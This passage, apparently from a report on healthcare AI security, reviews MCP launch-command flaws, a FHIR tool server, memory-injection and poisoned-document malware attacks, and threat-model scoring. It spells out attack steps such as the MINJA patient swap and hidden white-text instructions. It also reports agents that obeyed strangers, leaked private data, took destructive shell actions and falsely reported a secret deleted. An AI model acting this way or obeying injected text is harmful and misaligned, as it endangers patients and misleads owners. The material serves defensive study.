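- Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered only network servers on its settings page. Its own server still accepted STDIO settings if a logged-in user altered the request, and the researchers ran commands on Letta's production machines.
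- Flowise permitted only certain programs and removed special characters. The researchers got past this with a permitted program that could itself start others.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its AI agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. Hostile text from a website could make the agent add an entry, and the editor then ran the new command without asking (CVE-2026-30615).

OX Security calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although by its own account the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. The case still matters for hospitals because permission to write one particular file was enough to turn prompt injection into code execution, in an application that may have had no shell tool.

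Attackers can exploit settings that don't look like commands, such as a server's name. OSV's *CVE-2025-62801* (2025) records a flaw in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP software. On Windows, someone who could influence a server's name could run commands when a user installed that server in the Cursor code editor. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 5.4, partly because a user has to run the installer.

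OX Security estimates that the affected software has had more than 150 million downloads and that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. Neither number is much help in judging the risk to a given hospital, because downloads include every copy of a kit, and an application that always launches the same command isn't exposed to this attack. The company also sells a product that detects the problem. Stronger evidence comes from the six live platforms where its researchers ran commands, and from the CVEs for individual products. The report's table of these products has ten entries but gives two of them the same CVE number, so at least one entry is probably wrong. When the report came out, the table marked only three of the ten as patched.

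### Whether STDIO itself is flawed

OX Security blames the design of the official kits. It asked Anthropic to require developers to define the permitted commands in advance, or at least to turn on a setting whose name warns of the danger before a kit could run arbitrary commands. It argues that either change would protect every product built on the kits.

Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected. In the statement ITPro quotes, it said the attack requires the user's explicit permission to change the settings file. Other developers gave similar answers. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain replied that an application's author must check untrusted input, and FastMCP replied that STDIO starts a subprocess by design.

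Anthropic is right that a function for launching programs has to launch programs. The kit also can't check in advance whether a command will start a genuine MCP server, because a program has to run before it can respond as one. Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited his own company's MCP server after the report, largely agrees. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he blames applications that let untrusted input reach the launch settings, and says that calling this a flaw at the core of MCP is "a little generous".

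The argument from permission is weaker. It suits a desktop program whose user owns the computer and sees the command before approving it, but a visitor to someone else's LangFlow server has no authority to approve commands there, and Windsurf didn't show its user the change. OX Security is also right that default settings influence what developers do. Telling developers to be careful is unlikely to be enough when the makers of many separate products pass outside input to the same function.

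Some of its proposed remedies would work better than others. The Flowise case is evidence against a simple list of permitted programs, since one of those programs could start others. Allowing only fixed commands, including their arguments, would be much safer. But some products exist to let users add any server they like, so their developers would probably switch the restriction off. The alarming setting would at least make that decision easy to spot in a code review.

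The MCP project had dealt with part of the problem before the report. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring clients that install servers with one click to show the user the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. The project adopted the rule, though Delimarsky acknowledged that it wouldn't stop a user from approving a malicious command. It also offers no protection when an attacker submits settings directly to a web application.

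After OX Security first contacted Anthropic, the company added a warning to its security policy that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now states that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions must enforce the separation themselves. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients launch servers in a sandbox with few permissions, but doesn't require it. In June 2026 the project set up a group to study security, and its *Security Charter* includes the isolation of STDIO servers in the group's scope.

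The July 2026 specification leaves the launch mechanism unchanged, and the announcement of the new specification and kits mentions no limit on launch commands. One small difference is that the new pages on transports omit the advice in the Model Context Protocol (2025) that clients support STDIO whenever possible. For now, a hospital has to rely on the application's developer. It can ask the vendor whether the agent can write to the file that holds the launch settings, and who can change those settings.

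### A tool server for health records

The software company WSO2 publishes an open-source MCP server that connects AI applications to any record system with a FHIR interface. Scripps AI Enablement's *WSO2 FHIR MCP Server* lists Epic and Oracle Health, two large EHR suppliers, among the compatible systems and dates version 0.10.0 to October 2025. The server's documentation, included in Socket's package listing *fhir-mcp-server*, describes seven tools. One reports which record types and searches the FHIR system supports, and another identifies the current user. The other five search for, read, create, replace and delete records.

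The tool server normally uses OAuth, a common login standard. The user signs in on the record system's own page and approves a set of permissions. The tool server then receives an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary pass, and attaches it to its requests. The record system can reject a request that the token doesn't cover, so a server can have a delete tool without every user being able to delete records.

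By default, the server uses Streamable HTTP, listens only on its own machine and requires authorization. These defaults are much safer than Ruflo's were. However, the instructions for running the server in Docker, a widely used container system, tell users to switch off authorization when running it locally, and say that a later release will fix this. They also publish the server's network port, which Docker opens to other machines unless the operator restricts it.

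An operator who followed these instructions on a hospital network could end up with a tool server that had no login, like Ruflo's. None of the seven tools runs commands, so this would not allow remote code execution. If the record system still required a token, an intruder without one could not access the records. However, the documentation also describes a setting that stores one fixed token and uses it for all requests. With that setting, anyone who could reach the server might be able to read or change whatever the token allowed, for example by deleting an allergy from a patient's record.

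A command injection like the one in the Figma server would require a coding error in one of the tools. The tools only need to send web requests, so they have no obvious reason to use a shell, but only a review of the code could confirm that they don't. Smimite recommends searching a server's source for functions that run code or commands, then following every tool argument to the point where it leaves the program. If an attacker found such an error, the attacker's commands would run in the program that holds the access token and the hospital's OAuth secret.

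The documentation's example for connecting VS Code to the server through STDIO puts the launch command and the FHIR access token in the same block of a settings file. Anyone who could read the block would have the token, and could also run a program on that workstation if they could edit it. Claude Desktop users have to launch a local program, a small bridge called mcp-remote, even if they choose the network transport. MCPowered's *mcp security best practices*, an unsigned guide, reports that older versions of this bridge could run commands sent by a malicious server (CVE-2025-6514).

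Some health-record servers come closer to offering code execution as a feature. PyMedplum's *MCP Server* documents one for Medplum, an open-source health-record platform. The server is read-only by default, but the setting that lets the model save records also enables tools that create, deploy and run bots, Medplum's name for custom programs on its platform. A clinic that only wanted its assistant to file notes could therefore give the model a way to write and run code. The documentation recommends using a narrowly limited login with this setting, and the limits should cover bots as well as patient data.

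A tool server can also introduce the hostile text, for instance when it returns a record that includes a patient's portal message. The model may then call a tool on another server connected to the same client, so a FHIR server with no execution point could supply the text for an attack on a server like the vulnerable Figma one. Hospitals should therefore assess all the servers connected to a client together.

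Hospitals can search public vulnerability databases for their tool servers, including any that handle FHIR data or DICOM, the standard format for medical images. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety. The Figma server had about 600,000 downloads when Imperva examined it, while WSO2's server is listed at 456 a week, so far fewer people are likely to have looked for its flaws. A server that a hospital wrote itself will probably never appear in a database. The search can also miss known flaws, because an advisory about mcp-remote or FastMCP may not mention health records.

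## Experiments on agents that run code or act on medical text

Source code and advisories show where an attacker's text could run as code, but not whether a model would write that code. Researchers have attacked working agents to find out. One team attacked an agent that queries health records and another got agents to run malware, but neither team got a health-records agent to run malware.

### An agent that queries health records

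The clinical agent was EHRAgent, a research system that works much like the cohort assistant. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EHRAgent*, built it so that clinicians could question a patient database without waiting for a data engineer. If a doctor asks about aspirin prescriptions, the question goes through these steps:

1. The program gives the model descriptions of the database's tables and columns. The model notes which ones matter, in this case the drug names in the prescriptions table.
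2. The program searches its long-term memory for the four past questions whose wording is closest to the new one. It adds them to the prompt as examples, together with the code that answered them.
3. The model writes a Python script, which can call ready-made functions for looking up records and doing calculations.
4. An executor, which is an ordinary program, extracts the script from the reply and runs it in the local environment.
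5. If the script fails, the executor returns the type, text and location of the error. The model suggests a likely cause and then writes a corrected script.
6. The loop ends when the model marks its answer as final, or after ten rounds.

The code runs in step 4. Shi and colleagues describe the executor without mentioning a sandbox or any limit on what a script may do. Their stated precautions concern confidentiality. For example, they opted out of human review by Microsoft, which hosted the model. These precautions may have been enough for a test on archived records in which the researchers supplied all the questions.

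With GPT-4, EHRAgent correctly answered 59% of the questions about MIMIC-III and 53% of those about eICU, two research databases of intensive care records. When the researchers replaced the scripts with plans in ordinary language, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell to 25%. Removing the long-term memory instead lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep both the scripts and the memory, even though an attacker could exploit either.

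### Whether later clinical agents isolate their code

Some of the same researchers later added isolation in *MedAgentGym* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a training environment that gives each of its 72,413 biomedical coding tasks its own Docker container. The containers are meant to protect patient information and stop model-written code from damaging the host or its data. Agents can install missing packages from a terminal inside the container. Installing a package usually involves downloading outside code and running some of it, so the container may be separate from the host but still connected to the internet.

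Xu and colleagues compared 13 earlier benchmarks and found that three ran code. By their account, only one of those three, BioCoder, isolated its tasks.

*CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) continues EHRAgent's approach with newer models. It tests whether agents can monitor intensive care patients and answer questions about their records in the MIMIC-IV database. The model writes Python code between two markers, and the code runs in a session that persists between steps. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. When the models worked only from the raw tables, the best one answered 53% of the questions correctly. The researchers measured accuracy and did not attack the agents.

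The paper describes no isolation around the Python session. The prompt forbids the model from opening its own database connection, but only because this would cause errors, and the rule can't block a script that opens one anyway.

CodeClinic also saves some of the model's code for reuse. In one part of the project, a model reads clinical guidelines and writes functions that calculate, for example, a score for organ failure. Another agent tests each function on about 100 labelled cases. If more than 90% of the answers are right, the function goes into a library that other models can load it from.

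This test checks only what a function returns, so a function that calculated the score correctly and also copied the patient's record to another machine could pass. Outside text can also enter the system, because a language model compiles the guidelines from articles in PubMed, a public index of medical literature. Ossowski and colleagues inspected the resulting summaries for quality. Even without an attacker, a single bad function would be a problem in a hospital version, where it could run for every patient. A team that reuses the published code should check how the session runs and review the library as it would any other software.

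### Redirecting a query through the agent's memory

EHRAgent's memory also carries text from one user to another. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, used it to make the agent look up the wrong patient. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker can ask questions and see the answers, but cannot edit the memory directly or change other users' questions. The attack assumes that all users share one memory.

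Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the data of patient B:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now under B.
2. The model accepts the claim. It repeats it in its reasoning and writes code that looks up B. The agent stores the question, the reasoning and the code.
3. The attacker asks more questions of this kind and shortens the false claim each time. The agent now retrieves the earlier records as examples, so the model keeps making the switch. Eventually the stored question looks like any other question about A.
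4. A clinician asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the stored records because they resemble the question, and the model follows their pattern and writes code that looks up B.

The clinician has typed nothing unusual. A nurse using the cohort assistant might notice the wrong patient number after opening the panel that shows the script, but the finished answer could look normal.

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on a version of EHRAgent that used GPT-4. For each database, they chose nine pairs of a victim and a replacement, and sent 15 attack questions per pair, mixed with 50 harmless ones. On MIMIC-III, where the attack swapped patients, the model produced the false reasoning for 96% of the attack questions. It then made the swap in response to 57% of later test questions about the victim. On eICU, where the attack swapped one medication for another, 90% of the later questions triggered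 the swap. Because the attacks had different targets, the difference between 57% and 90% is weak evidence of a difference between the databases.

On average, the agent was about as accurate as before on questions that didn't mention the victim, so a hospital that monitored only the agent's overall accuracy would probably miss the attack.

In a test with three of the MIMIC-III pairs, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% as the number of harmless questions in the memory rose from 25 to 100. On eICU, it stayed above 80% throughout. A busy hospital system could hold many thousands of harmless questions, which might weaken the attack, although an attacker could also send more questions or send them shortly before the victim's.

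The measured rates apply to a variant of EHRAgent that differed from the original in ways that probably helped the attacker. The variant stored every exchange, because the researchers assumed users could not judge whether an answer was right, whereas the original stores only successful solutions. It also compared questions by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, while the original counts differences in spelling.

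In one promising defence, the researchers asked GPT-4o to flag questions containing a claim that one patient's data was under another's name. It caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III, but the instruction is specific to this attack. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, GPT-4o caught 123 attack questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones, which would make the agent nearly unusable.

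Giving each user a separate memory would remove the route described above. An attacker could still hijack the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues object, but stealing a doctor's account is considerably harder than asking questions from one's own, so the change would be worthwhile.

### What remote code execution would need

MINJA changed the code that the agent generated, but only by replacing one patient or drug with another. The attacker controlled only the arguments of an ordinary database lookup, so this isn't remote code execution. It could still harm a patient, for instance if a doctor prescribed a drug based on someone else's kidney function.

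The MINJA experiments tested only whether the model repeated the false reasoning. To achieve RCE, an attacker would have to make the model write commands of the attacker's choosing, which it might refuse more often than a lookup under the wrong number. The agent would then have to store the script, which the original EHRAgent does only if the script answers the question successfully. When a later question retrieved the record, the model would have to copy the commands and not just the general approach. Finally, the executor would have to run them under an account with access to something worth attacking.

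An attacker who can question the agent may not need to store hostile code in its memory. If the model will write such code when asked, the executor runs it at once. Storing a script becomes more useful if the hospital runs each script with the permissions of the person who asked the question, because the stored script could later run with the permissions of a user who has more access than the attacker.

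### Poisoned documents and malware

In another set of experiments, the attacker's code did run, on test machines outside health care. For *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues used LangChain and the related framework LangGraph to build agents that could run terminal commands. They tested 18 models available by July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. An attack counted as successful if the agent started malware that connected back to a second virtual machine, from which the researchers could control the first.

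They tried three routes:

- A user typed the hostile instructions directly. In this test, 17 of the 18 models ran the malware.
- The researchers hid the instructions in a document that the agent could search, as tiny white text on a white background. An innocent user then asked a normal question, and the agent retrieved the poisoned passage. Fifteen models ran the malware.
- An agent without a terminal read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had one. All 18 models ran the malware.

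These figures count a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded even once. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions and ran each up to three times, so a model could face up to 18 attempts. This is a fair measure if an attacker can keep trying, but it overstates the chance that any one document will work. The most effective version succeeded in 78% of cases when delivered through a poisoned document, and in every case when delivered through another agent.

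The attack through a document most closely resembles a hostile referral letter. The user did nothing wrong and had no reason to be suspicious, because every affected agent also answered the question correctly. Systems that search documents usually split them into short passages, but the researchers made the attack easier by keeping all the hostile text in one passage so that the agent would retrieve it whole. The cohort assistant puts the entire letter into the prompt, so an attacker there wouldn't have to worry about the text being split.

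In this experiment, splitting the work between two agents made the system less safe, even though the agent that read outside text could not run anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models had refused the hidden instructions when they came from a document, but ran the same malware when another agent told them to. The second agent received only the command, without any persuasive text. A hospital that separates reading from execution therefore also has to control what the first agent can instruct the second to do.

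In the direct test, five models identified the request as malicious and still carried it out. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat having a tool as permission to use it. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments didn't examine the models' internal workings.

The agent ran as a standard user on an unmodified Linux installation, so the malware started with that user's rights and needed no administrator password. In the cohort assistant, malware would start with the rights of the service account, which can read the uploaded letters and the reporting database.

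The researchers also replaced the open terminal with narrower tools and repeated the tests on three models. One was meant only to check whether another machine responded. A user or a document could still get all three models to run the malware, because the tool, like the Figma server, let a second command follow the address. The attack failed when one agent passed it to another, because the second agent used only the address.

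The attacks were more successful against a tool built around a program with its own option for running other commands. They succeeded on all three models, even between agents. Starting a program without a shell would prevent the first problem but not this one, so a developer also has to restrict which options the model can set.

The test machines had few of the protections that a hospital might have. The researchers gave the agents only brief standing instructions to work efficiently and securely, and deliberately left out more elaborate warnings. The victim machine could also connect freely to the attacker's. A hospital that blocked connections to unknown outside addresses might have stopped the attacker from taking control, although the malware would still have started.

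### Injection in medical conversations

None of the malware tests involved medical text, so they don't show whether models are more careful when a patient's health is at stake. Lee, Jun and colleagues examined this in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), using a simulation that involved no patients and ran no code.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient, such as a pregnant woman with nausea or a man with a headache, asks a chatbot for advice. Each conversation had six turns. In half of the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. Some of these instructions promoted a product in terms that suited the patient's condition, and others cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers then checked whether the fourth turn contained an unsafe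 recommendation.

The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94%) and in 4 of 108 without one. Two turns later, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection. The three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and cheap, and their makers had already released more capable ones. Claude 3 Haiku resisted best, and it refused all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

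To see whether stronger models would do better, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario in October 2025 with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time, code in the patient's browser added the hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe recommendation in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it in four. None of the models gave it without the injection. Five runs per model are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that the newer models were still vulnerable.

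The attacker in this study had unusually good access. Someone who can alter messages in a patient's browser has already compromised that browser, for example through a malicious extension. The model also received the hidden instructions as part of the user's own message, whereas it would receive a referral letter as outside content. The 94% success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often instructions hidden in a letter would work.

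The results show that models can still follow hostile instructions in a medical setting. A hospital can't use these results to estimate how often a model would write harmful code, because a model that gives dangerous advice about a drug might still refuse a suspicious command, and another might do the opposite.

### Agents with a shell and an inbox

The most recent of these attack experiments, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), used more capable models and gave them far more freedom. Its six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to chat channels, long-term memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model with publicly available weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access, and some also had administrator rights. They could send email, talk to people on the chat service Discord,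 and rewrite their own instructions.

Each agent had an owner, who set it up and was supposed to be in charge. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The resulting paper presents eleven case studies and describes failed attempts, including a prompt injection broadcast to the agents. The researchers wanted to find out which failures could happen and did not try to measure how often they would.

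In the case most relevant to RCE, a researcher asked two Claude agents that the researcher did not own to run shell commands, list and create files, show file contents and transfer data. The requests involved no technical trick, and the agents carried out most of them without involving the owner. They refused to hand over their configuration files, a request that looked more suspicious. The commands were harmless, but the person who chose them had no authority over the machine and reached it only through a conversation. This meets the definition of RCE, with the agent's own shell tool as the execution point.

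Whether an agent complied seemed to depend more on how a request looked than on who made it. One of the Claude agents treated a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address while doing so. If a hospital agent answered anyone on the staff chat, a porter could get the same results as a pharmacist.

A researcher also persuaded one of the Kimi agents that he urgently needed a list of recent emails, and received the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him. He then obtained the full text of nine. Another agent managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank account and medical details. It refused a direct request for the social security number, but disclosed it along with the bank account and medical details when asked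 for the whole email. A filter that checks only for requests that mention sensitive data would miss the request for the whole email.

In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no delete function, so after some discussion it used its shell to reset its own email program. Its owner then had to reinstall the software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the email provider's server. After an incident, a hospital would have to examine its systems directly, because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong.

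The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers, as intended. They did not protect the emails, because each agent had legitimate access to its mailbox from inside the machine. A virtual machine would likewise not protect patient records that a clinical agent needs to do its work.

This was an early and unreliable installation. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people started most of the agents' actions. The owners had left the tools unrestricted, which a careful hospital would not allow. Shapira and colleagues show that current models can fail in these ways, but a hospital therefore can't use the results to estimate how often its own, more restricted agent would fail.

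### How the experiments compare

The four attack studies differ so much that their success rates don't belong on one scale.

| Study | Models | What the attacker could do | What counted as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-4 in the tests on health records | Ask questions from an ordinary account | The agent's reasoning switched to another patient or drug |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | 18 models available by July 2025 | Type a prompt or plant a document | Malware started and connected to the attacker |
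| Lee and colleagues | Three small models and three flagship models | Alter a patient's message on its way to the model | The model gave unsafe medical advice |
| Shapira and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Talk to the agent by chat or email | No single measure; the paper reports individual cases |

The older results are limited evidence about a product on sale now because they come from older models. GPT-4 in particular is several generations old, and developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions. Only the last study attacked models from 2026, and it did not repeat the memory attack or the malware tests. CodeClinic ran 2026 models on realistic clinical coding tasks, but without an attacker. None of these studies measured how often an attack succeeds when a current model with a code interpreter reads a letter containing malicious instructions, which is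 the case that matters most to a hospital using the cohort assistant.

The experiments lacked a hospital's defences, which may matter as much as the age of the models. No clinician reviewed the advice in the medical simulation, and a doctor would very probably have stopped a prescription for thalidomide in pregnancy. Clinical review protects much less against malware. In the poisoned-document tests the visible answer was correct, so even a doctor who checked it carefully would have found nothing wrong.

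A vendor can get more relevant evidence by testing its own product. It could put an instruction to create an empty file into a made-up referral letter, upload the letter to a test installation, and see whether the file appears. Because models don't respond the same way every time, the vendor should repeat the test with different wordings, and again whenever it changes the model. The product is exposed if the file appears, but a negative result is less conclusive because an attacker may find a wording that the vendor didn't try.

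## Which healthcare configurations are exposed, according to threat models

Hospitals often have to judge a product's security before they have a test installation to attack. Security engineers can still analyze the product using a threat model, a structured description of what a system has to protect, who might attack it and what each attacker can already do. A threat model helps a hospital decide which attacks to test for and notice when one protection would block several of them, but it doesn't show that an attack would work.

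The threats a model covers depend on its assumptions about attackers. If a threat model of the cohort assistant assumed that attackers never have a staff password, it would cover a hostile referral letter but not an intruder who had stolen a nurse's account.

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps. The goal is at the top, and the branches are different ways to reach it. For the cohort assistant, the goal might be to run code on the application server. On one branch, the attacker uses either an uploaded letter or a stolen account to get hostile text into the prompt, and the model turns that text into a script. On another, the attacker reaches the server over the network and exploits a flaw in its login page. An attack-defence tree also shows which defences obstruct which steps.

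### Three goals in a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, drew attack-defence trees for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. They analysed a design, not a running product. The design includes a web application, a platform that holds the health records, a language model, and outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases. An orchestrator plans the tasks, calls the tools and stores intermediate results, much as the framework does in the cohort assistant.

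There is one tree for each of three goals:

- **Interfering with medical procedures**, for example by changing a treatment recommendation. The attacker could inject prompts, take over someone else's session with the model, manipulate the orchestrator, tamper with the model or intercept web traffic.
- **Leaking health records.** Stolen sessions could expose them, as could a cache that returns one user's answer to another, or a model that memorised records during training.
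- **Disrupting access to records.** An attacker could flood the system with prompts, trap agents in endless loops or overload an outside service.

RCE is not one of the goals, but an attacker who could run code on the orchestrator's server might achieve any of them. In the branch closest to RCE, an attacker manipulates the orchestrator by adding a task that calls an unsafe tool. If that tool were a Python interpreter, as in the cohort assistant, this branch would lead to RCE.

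In most branches, the attacker has to meet a precondition before carrying out the attack. For prompt injection, the precondition is control of the channel that carries prompts to the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to get it: stealing a user's account, infecting a user's computer, being a malicious user, stealing a key that gives programs access, or intercepting web traffic.

Nagaraja and Bahsi analyzed a design, which has no CVEs. For each attack step, they therefore looked for a published flaw that matched and used its ratings for ease of attack. CVE-2024-5184 represents direct injection, for example, and CVE-2025-46059 indirect injection. If several flaws matched a step, they used the one easiest to exploit. If none matched, they adapted the ratings of a similar flaw.

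The CVEs are therefore comparisons, not evidence that any clinical product contains these flaws. Another analyst could reasonably choose different CVEs and get different scores.

### How to calculate a score

The study uses version 3.1 of CVSS, which the non-profit organisation FIRST maintains. A base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage it does. The formula for the first part is:

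Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a fixed set of values:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker has to be) | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

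The values for privileges change slightly if an attack crosses from one security domain into another, but Nagaraja and Bahsi assume that it doesn't.

An attack that works over a network, has low complexity, and needs no login or user action has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. If the complexity is high, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and the result falls to 2.22.

Damage has three parts: confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each counts as 0.56 if the impact is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The formula is:

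Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

For interference with medical procedures, Nagaraja and Bahsi set integrity to high and confidentiality and availability to none, which gives an impact score of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, up to a maximum of 10, and is rounded up to one decimal place under NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The low-complexity attack scores 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49, or 7.5, which CVSS rates as high. The high-complexity attack scores 2.22 + 3.60 = 5.82, or 5.9, which is medium.

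### Scoring the prompt injection path

A path has several steps, so the study needs rules for combining them. For prompt injection, the calculation goes like this:

1. Score the five ways to control the prompt channel. An infected computer scores 3.89, a stolen account and a malicious user 2.84 each, intercepted traffic 2.22 and a stolen key 2.07.
2. Take the highest score, 3.89, because an attacker will choose the easiest way.
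3. Give the injection the complexity that most of the preconditions have. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection does too.
4. Score direct and indirect injection and take the higher result. Both score 3.89.
5. Take the lower of the results from steps 2 and 4, because the attacker has to complete both stages. The path scores 3.89.
6. Add the impact of 3.60 and round up. The base score is 7.5.

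Nagaraja and Bahsi then added defences and recalculated the path:

| Defences | Path exploitability | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie each session to an approved device | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five ways into the prompt channel | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Add guardrails to the prompts only | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all five ways and have a person approve risky actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

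The guardrails include cleaning up unusual characters, marking outside text as data and rejecting attempts to override instructions. They raise the complexity of the injection from low to high, which lowers the score from 7.5 to 5.9. On the study's cost scale of 1 to 4, they are rated from 1 to 3, while human approval is rated 4 because it needs staff time.

Human approval doesn't lower the score further when the hospital has already protected the prompt channel, because approval makes the injection only as hard as getting into the channel already was. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval as a safeguard for serious clinical actions.

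### What the scores leave out

The score falls to 5.9 because Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed, without measuring it, that guardrails make injection a high-complexity attack. Ye and colleagues' experiments give a reason to doubt this assumption, since models represented some outside text as a user's request even when it was tagged as something else. A hospital that tested the same guardrails might find that they stopped most injections or very few.

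The calculation is also a poor fit for a hostile referral letter. The tree includes instructions hidden in outside content, but the calculation places them after the five ways into the prompt channel, and a GP who writes a letter doesn't need a stolen password or an infected computer. Protecting all five ways gives the lowest score in the table but wouldn't stop the letter.

Thirteen of the 15 branches in the three trees have the same score, 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that this is because they chose attacks over a network, assumed no defences at the outset and gave each goal one kind of damage. They warn against treating equal scores as equal risks and use the numbers mainly to compare defences.

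RCE would usually score higher, because an attacker who controls a server can typically read its data, change it and shut the server down. With all three kinds of damage rated high, the score for the easiest attack rises from 7.5 to 9.8, which is also the published score for LangChain's data-table agent. If the attacker's code also escaped from a sandbox, the score could reach 10, because FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) treats an escape as an attack that crosses into another security domain.

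FIRST combines steps differently. In its guide's example of a two-flaw chain, the first flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effects if a user takes some action, and the second lets a local user take over the machine. FIRST uses the exploitability of the first flaw and the impact of the second, which gives a score of 8.8. Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule would use the lower exploitability of the two and give 7.8. FIRST's approach makes more sense here because an attacker who has exploited the first flaw already has the local access that the second requires.

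A base score also ignores a hospital's own defences and priorities. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-50589* (2024), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a medical office's FHIR interface that anyone on the local network could query without logging in. It exposed patient records but did not run code, and its score is 7.5. An office can adjust a score like this for its own circumstances:

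- If a firewall limits attackers to the same part of the network, the office can change the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent". For a flaw that affects only confidentiality and is otherwise easy to exploit, the score falls from 7.5 to 6.5.
- If the office also decides that confidentiality is especially important for its records, the score rises to 8.3.

FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and that people shouldn't rely on it alone to assess risk. FIRST lists threats to life, financial losses and the number of customers affected as outside the scope of CVSS. Logging and alerts don't change the scores in Nagaraja and Bahsi's study either, because they help staff respond to an attack but don't make it harder to carry out.

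### How other healthcare threat models differ

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) used a different scale for the same system in a companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They rated each attack's likelihood and potential harm from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two numbers. Likelihood depended on how much technical skill and knowledge of clinical work an attacker would need.

This scale separates attacks that CVSS rates equally. Prompt injection and manipulation of the orchestrator both score 7.5 in the CVSS study, but in the companion study prompt injection has a likelihood of 4 because it needs little skill and no medical knowledge. Manipulating the orchestrator is rated only 2 or 3 because the attacker has to understand how the system assigns tasks and be able to alter its internal messages.

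The highest risk was a wrong diagnosis of a critical illness, which scored 20 out of 25. Corrupted advice on medication scored 16 and unauthorised procedures scored 12. Of the three, unauthorised procedures are the most similar to RCE, because the model's text has to lead to an action. Nagaraja and Bahsi gave them a likelihood of 3 because the attacker needs both a successful injection and an orchestrator that acts on the result without enough checks. The cohort assistant runs the model's script as part of its normal work, so the second condition would already be met. By the same reasoning, RCE in the cohort assistant might deserve a likelihood of 4.

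These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They planned to have clinicians and security specialists review them, but had not yet done so.

Both studies build on a 2025 threat model, Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, which maps 33 data flows between the system's users, programs and databases. It uses the STRIDE method to check each part of the system for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Its list of attacks includes insecure output handling, the weakness that lets a program run a model's text as code.

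STRIDE relies on trust boundaries, which separate parts of a system that have different levels of trust. The 2025 study examines data that crosses a boundary and generally treats data that stays inside one as trusted. In the cohort assistant, the framework and the Python interpreter share a machine, so an analyst could easily draw one boundary around both and never examine the script as it passes to the interpreter. Drawing a separate boundary around anything that runs code would bring that step into the analysis.

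Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, went further and tested a threat model by attacking an application. The application writes medical reports, including reports on patients who may have Covid-19. Kearns considered three kinds of attacker:

- a logged-in user who alters the request that the browser sends to the server
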